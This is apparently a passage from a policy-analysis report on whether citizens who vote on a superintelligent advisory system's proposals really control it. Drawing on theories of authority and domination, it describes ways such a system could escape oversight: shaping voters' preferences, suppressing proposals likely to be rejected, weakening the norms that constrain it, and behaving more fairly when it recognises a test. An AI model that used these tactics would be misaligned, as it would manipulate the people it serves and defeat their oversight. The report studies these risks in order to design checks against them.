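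The argument is therefore valid only if we also assume that the system has an aim about the result, and that neither voters' fixed values nor independent sources are strong enough to resist its influence. An ordinary reward for completing projects could give the system such an aim. Resistance varies from ballot to ballot, so the same system might decide every close vote and no lopsided ones.

### Formal and real authority

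Economists have a model of bosses who hold the right to decide but approve whatever reaches them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board, which executives may dominate, and executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

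In the model, a boss hires a subordinate to look for projects. Neither knows at first which projects are good, and some are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. The boss learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability by working harder.

If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it, because she expects to gain something from it and might do much worse by guessing. If neither learns them, nothing happens. So the subordinate has real authority with probability

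*(1 − E) × e*

Under popular command, voters are the boss and the system is the subordinate. Suppose voters find out for themselves which project suits them best in one ballot in twenty (*E* = 0.05), and the system always knows (*e* = 1). The system then has real authority in 95 per cent of ballots, or 114 of the 120 held in ten years.

That may do little harm if the system usually wants what voters would want. Suppose the system and voters would favour the same project 90 per cent of the time. Voters get their best project in the six ballots they decide and in about 103 of the other 114. They overrule the system only if they are informed and disagree with it, which happens in half of one per cent of ballots, or less than once in ten years.

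| How often the system and voters favour the same project | Times voters overrule it in 120 ballots | Ballots in which voters get their best project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0 | 120 |
| 90 per cent | 0.6 | 109 |
| 50 per cent | 3 | 63 |

The voting record barely distinguishes these cases. In the last one, voters get the wrong project 57 times and object three times. Aghion and Tirole mention measuring real authority by how often bosses overrule subordinates, but they warn that a subordinate may not propose something he knows will be rejected. A system that held back proposals in this way, and could predict every rejection, would never be overruled.

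Voters who approve nearly everything aren't necessarily being foolish, because in this model they can be better off giving up real authority. If the system always knows the facts and agrees with voters 90 per cent of the time, checking is worth only a tenth of what it would be worth without the system. Suppose that the burden of learning the facts rises with the square of *E*, the chance that voters learn them. Then voters who learn the facts in 5 per cent of ballots with the system would have learned them in 50 per cent without it. Over 120 ballots, they get their best project 109 times with the system. Without it, they would have got their best project 60 times and nothing the other 60.

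### An adviser that changes the people it serves

The bargain depends on the voters' preferences staying the same. Aghion and Tirole treat the degree of agreement between boss and subordinate as fixed, and note that a boss might raise it by recruiting or training subordinates who share her aims. Under popular command, the system is the subordinate, and it could raise agreement by changing what the voters want.

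Suppose that ten years of advice raises agreement from 90 to 99 per cent. Checking is now worth a hundredth of what it would be worth without the system, so by the same reasoning *E* falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The system has real authority in 99.5 per cent of ballots, and voters overrule it about once in 1,700 years. Yet they get the project they prefer in 119 ballots out of 120, which is more often than before. The improvement would look the same if the system had learned to serve them better, so a high rate of satisfied voters doesn't show whether the voters' preferences changed or the system's did.

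Checking the system is harder for an electorate than for a single boss, for several reasons. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a project with several owners, each owner gets only a share of the gain and so has less reason to investigate. Under some assumptions about costs, the group as a whole learns less. But because the owners all want the same thing, only one of them needs to find the facts. If each of ten million voters had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a fault in the system's briefing, someone almost certainly would, but they would then have to convince millions of others.

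In the model, a boss also investigates less when she must decide quickly, and a subordinate with an unwelcome project may delay proposing it to leave her less time. The delay may backfire if she treats it as a warning. To give voters more time, the country could require the system to publish proposals months before a ballot. It could also hold fewer ballots. A voter with six hours a year for public questions has half an hour for each monthly vote but an hour and a half for each quarterly one.

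Uninformed voters still have some power if they can check evidence once they see it. Aghion and Tirole show that when some projects would do real damage, an uninformed boss can refuse everything until the subordinate proves that his proposal isn't one of them. Voters could similarly reject any project that arrives without evidence an outside laboratory can confirm. This would keep out the worst options but leave the system to choose among the rest.

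Aghion and Tirole also distinguish approving blindly from choosing not to intervene. A boss may let a small matter go even though she knows she would have preferred something else, because constant interference would discourage the subordinate. Similarly, voters still command the bus service if they deliberately leave timetables to the system and could overrule it if the buses stopped coming.

### What popular control requires

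The model measures who decides, but does not specify how much control citizens ought to have. The philosopher Pettit (2013) argues in *Democratic control* that a state is legitimate to the extent that its people control the order it imposes on them. They control it if their influence is individualised, unconditioned and efficacious, and pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, each citizen must have an equal share of the influence, which must not depend on anyone else's goodwill and must be strong enough to make a real difference.

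Citizens need more than influence to command the system. In an example of Pettit's, recounted in an essay from IEET, an institute for ethics and technology, a man stands in the road and waves his arms. He changes how people drive, but he doesn't direct the traffic as a police officer would. Similarly, ten million votes might change how the system pursues what it wants without changing what it gets.

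Popular command does well on two of Pettit's three conditions, since everybody has one vote and the system carries out the result. It does badly on the third, because the voters' influence depends on the system's restraint if the system could steer any close vote and refrains only by choice.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) argues that an agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will, even if it never does. Interference includes misrepresenting an option through deception or manipulation. He gives the example of a committee that always decides by standards the whole community accepts, but still dominates people because nothing forces it to decide that way. By this standard, a kind and honest superintelligence could dominate an electorate without ever misleading anyone.

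Being subject to someone else's power isn't always domination. Pettit describes a person who keeps taking impulsive weekend trips abroad that she can't afford, so she gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over on a Friday, he is carrying out her will. Voters could bind the system in the same way, for example by ordering it never to discuss a ballot in the final week, even if they beg it to. But unlike the friend, who can't change his instructions, the system could influence the vote that sets its own.

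Pettit doesn't think majority command would be enough, even with an ideal adviser, because the majority's will can dominate those who don't share it. He therefore asks for shared control through elections, courts, independent audits, public protest and a constitution that is hard to amend. His test is whether people who lose can blame an unwelcome decision on "tough luck". The 4.9 million people on the losing side of the ballot might accept an honest defeat as bad luck, but they could hardly do so after learning that the system had picked the morning's news to beat them. If they never learned, they might feel no resentment, but Pettit says people can be dominated without knowing it.

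His conditions can be hard to satisfy together. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, points out that a government may obey every norm that all citizens share and still do something no citizen accepts, because each citizen also holds norms that others reject. He then constructs a case in which a citizen changes her mind and gets a worse result by her new standards.

To adapt his case to the surplus, suppose that citizens set limits and let the system choose within them. The system would most like to build computing centres for itself, then fund research, then build defences. Everyone agrees that the money must go to a project that saves lives directly, which rules out the computing centres. One group also thinks that present dangers come first, which would permit only the defences, but the others don't share that norm, so the system funds research.

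Now the group drops both norms and decides that only research is acceptable, which is what the system was already doing. But not everybody still shares the rule that lives must come first, so the system is free to build the computing centres, which the group still rejects. Ingham proves more generally that control of this kind must sometimes respond perversely or else let one citizen's views fix the policy. The case suggests an easy way for an adviser that shapes opinion to escape control: it can weaken the one rule that stands in the way, without convincing anybody that it needs more computers.

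### Power over what people want

The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that people can hold power by shaping what others want, so that no conflict arises and nobody complains. Political scientists had usually looked for power in open conflicts, by asking who got their way, or in the ability to keep a question off the agenda. If Lukes is right, the system could have the most power in a country where voters never overrule it.

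Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which had built and dominated Gary and had hardly needed to campaign.

To show that power has shaped people's wants, a critic has to say what they would otherwise have wanted. Lukes thought that evidence could come from times when power over people weakens and they begin to demand things they had never asked for. The nearest equivalent under popular command is the small group that votes without the system's help. But the people in Gary might also have stayed silent about pollution because they valued their jobs more than clean air, and a critic who dismissed that possibility would be replacing their judgement with his own.

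In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), the political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representatives always help to form the preferences of the people they represent. Voters work out what they want partly by hearing parties and campaigns describe the choice. If she is right, there is no finished popular will for politicians to match, and a democracy shouldn't be judged a failure merely because its politics shaped opinion. It should be judged by whether the process brings out objections and lets people organise around them.

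Disch's reply does not require the system to leave opinion untouched, which would be impossible. But it relies on rival descriptions of the choice, and those would disappear if the system were the only adviser, because anyone who objected to its description would have learned about floods and dementia from the system. On her account, it therefore matters more to have several advisers, and campaigns with their own evidence, than to return to the opinions citizens would have held without the system.

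Barring AI from voting doesn't ensure that citizens command the system, either. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) recommend keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions and using them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. Popular command follows the first half of this advice, since only humans vote. But the system would shape their preferences in the informal public sphere, before they voted, so the vote would only ratify what it wanted. Their advice is better suited to models that are one tool among many than to a single system advising a whole country.

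### A two-part test

These writers disagree about how much shaping is acceptable, but they all care what the result depends on. The test below, which is original to this report, builds on that concern with two questions about a vote.

- Would the result have changed if citizens' values had been different and the system's aims the same?
- Would the result have changed if the system's aims had been different and citizens' values the same?

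| Different values would change the result | Different aims would change the result | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Citizens command |
| Yes | Yes | Citizens and the system share control |
| No | Yes | Citizens ratify |
| No | No | The facts or the circumstances settle it |

The test ignores how satisfied people are, because they may approve of a system that follows their views or of one that has shaped them. Lazar and Manuali describe a project in which GPT-4 wrote statements based on what participants had said about their opinions. In a later check, 84 per cent said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. That is a good result, because GPT-4 had started from their views. A system that had spent years persuading people to accept its own statements might score just as well.

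In the earlier example of the storm study, everybody wanted whichever project did more good, so they were voting on a question of fact. An honest system that could choose its studies won 60 votes in a hundred for the defences if it wanted them and none if it wanted research, so its aims decided those 60 votes. The voters' values still mattered, because if they had insisted on being 90 per cent sure before building anything, the system could have won at most 33. The system and the voters therefore share control, and a duty to publish everything would return the system's share to the voters.

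The earlier choice was between research that would save 900 lives in thirty years' time and defences that would save 300 in five. A vote on it is a vote on values. The facts are settled, so full disclosure can't help, and the result ought to depend on how much voters care about the distant future.

The test has to vary the values people held before the advice began, because the system may have shaped the values they hold on polling day. If the test varied those later values, every honest count would pass, including one in which the system had chosen the values. Suppose that 60 per cent of one town and 40 per cent of another start out wanting to deal with the nearest danger first. If both towns vote 48 per cent for the defences after a year of advice, the original difference no longer affects the result. If they vote 56 and 44 per cent, most of the difference has survived.

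Towns could also converge because their residents heard good arguments, so convergence alone doesn't prove that the system steered them. Convergence is more suspicious when the towns always settle on the option easiest for the system to carry out.

The system's aims are most likely to affect its advice when citizens vote on its own powers, such as whether it may buy land without a magistrate's approval. A wrong decision in such a vote also does more lasting damage, because it can remove a means of correcting later ones. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss who hands over formal authority has less reason to stay informed, so citizens who gave up the requirement for a magistrate's approval might also know less about land purchases at the next vote.

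Each vote to expand the system's powers may look reasonable on its own. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes legislatures that see a system perform well in one field and rationally grant it another, until the powers they have kept mean little. Crises would speed this up, because people tend to approve emergency action that worked. Pettit raises a related objection to government by an ideal robot, arguing that unless later generations can question whether to keep it, they will live under the will of whoever installed it.

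A superintelligence's influence over public preferences is a reason to set a higher bar for votes that expand its powers than for votes that restrict them. An expansion could fail despite 53 per cent approval if only 49 per cent of a random group that voted without the system's help approved it. A simple majority would be enough to take a power back.

Nobody can rerun an election with different citizens or a different system, so both answers have to be estimates. To estimate whether the system's aims affect its briefing, developers could train two copies, reward one for a research win and the other for a defences win, and have each write the briefing under the rules in force. If the two briefings move test readers by the same amount, the rules are probably keeping those aims out. With 1,000 readers for each briefing, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points, so the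 test could miss an effect large enough to decide a ballot that turns on one voter in a hundred. With 20,000 each, the gap from chance could be about one point. Even then, a copy that recognised the test might write more fairly than it would before a real vote.

### Judging by results

Voters can also keep command by judging the system by its results. They may not understand why it recommended embankments, but they can see whether the town floods. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* bases its strongest case for a superintelligent authority on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people need to know the system's record but don't need to understand its reasoning.

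Schumpeter argued that people judge best what they experience often, and floods are rare. A town with a 2.5 per cent chance of flooding each year has a 78 per cent chance of staying dry for ten years without any embankment, so residents learn very little from dry streets about whether they needed one. Voters have even less evidence for judging research into ageing, because some of those who chose it may die before the results arrive.

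Pooling records from many towns helps, provided somebody independent does it. Without defences, a hundred such towns could be expected to have about 25 floods in ten years, so if only six occur, the defences seem to have worked. People can count the six floods themselves, but the 25 is an estimate. If the system supplies that estimate, it is judging its own work, and it could also explain a bad result by blaming unusual rain. Public rain gauges and a few comparable towns without embankments would let outsiders make their own estimate.

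The system could also change what people count as success. Raz's standard requires citizens to judge the record independently, but a far more capable system could foresee and shape the measures they use. If voters had learned over ten years to care about projects finishing on time, they might count an embankment built on schedule in the wrong valley as a success. Asking them afterwards whether they endorse how they came to that view has the same problem, because the system could have shaped that answer too.

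Correcting a mistake also costs money. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate can start a project without approval and the boss can stop it later. The boss does so only when the mistake would cost more than reversing it. Suppose that cancelling a public project costs 20 million, and that a mistaken one leaves voters 15 million worse off than the alternative. Voters would rationally let it stand. Eleven such mistakes in ten years would cost them 165 million, and they would never vote to reverse one. A system that knew the cost of reversal could keep the loss from each departure from voters' wishes just below it.

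Even with these limits, people voting on past results can catch mistakes they would miss when voting on forecasts. These votes work best if voters write down beforehand what would count as failure. For example, the sponsors of the embankments could state how many floods they expect in the next ten years, and a public office outside the system could publish the actual number. The system could still influence the original prediction, but no one could change the standard for failure afterwards.

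### Overseers who know far less than the system

All of these checks rely on people who can tell when something has gone wrong. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that political theory has always taken this for granted, because rulers and their overseers have always had roughly comparable minds. In its example of central banks, legislators may not follow the bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and help choose the next one, so if one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

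Following the system's reasons, questioning its conduct and deciding when to punish it all depend on being able to evaluate what it does. According to the argument, a much larger gap in ability would therefore make these three checks fail together. Suppose that each check misses one steered ballot in five. If they fail independently, one steered ballot in 125 escapes all three, but if they always fail on the same ballots, one in five does.

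The paper distinguishes between hidden reasoning and reasoning that no human could follow. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might reveal hidden reasoning. They would not help with a proof or a medical judgement that is too complex for anyone to grasp, and a superintelligence may be most useful in those cases. The paper finds that the system fails Pettit's standard because the gap between its reasoning and what citizens can understand is too large. Citizens can replace an official or redraw a mandate, but doing so does not make them any better at judging the next system.

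One objection is that the paper's result follows from its definitions. Its standards come from democratic theory, which expects citizens to be able to understand and contest decisions, so a system defined as beyond their understanding is bound to fail. The paper answers that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, and that central banks mostly pass on accountability. This shows that the standards can be met, but not that a superintelligence could have met them. The conclusion is better read as an account of what the checks have in common than as a discovery about future systems.

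The paper's case also differs from popular command, because its system holds powers of its own within constitutional limits, while here citizens keep every decision and can refuse any proposal. That protects them from a system that acts without their permission, but it protects them less from one that shapes what they permit, because they have to notice a reason to refuse.

Overseers don't always need comparable ability, though. Patients who can't perform surgery can still learn something about a hospital's surgeons from its death rates. The paper notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger AI models, and suggests confining a superintelligence to fields where people can assess the outcomes. On the monthly ballot, that would favour projects like flood defences, where outsiders can measure the river and count the floods. Ageing research would qualify only if independent hospitals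 ran the trials and published early results. No measurement could show whether citizens had been right to put a nearby life ahead of a distant one, so a good record in other fields gives the system's advice on that question no special weight.
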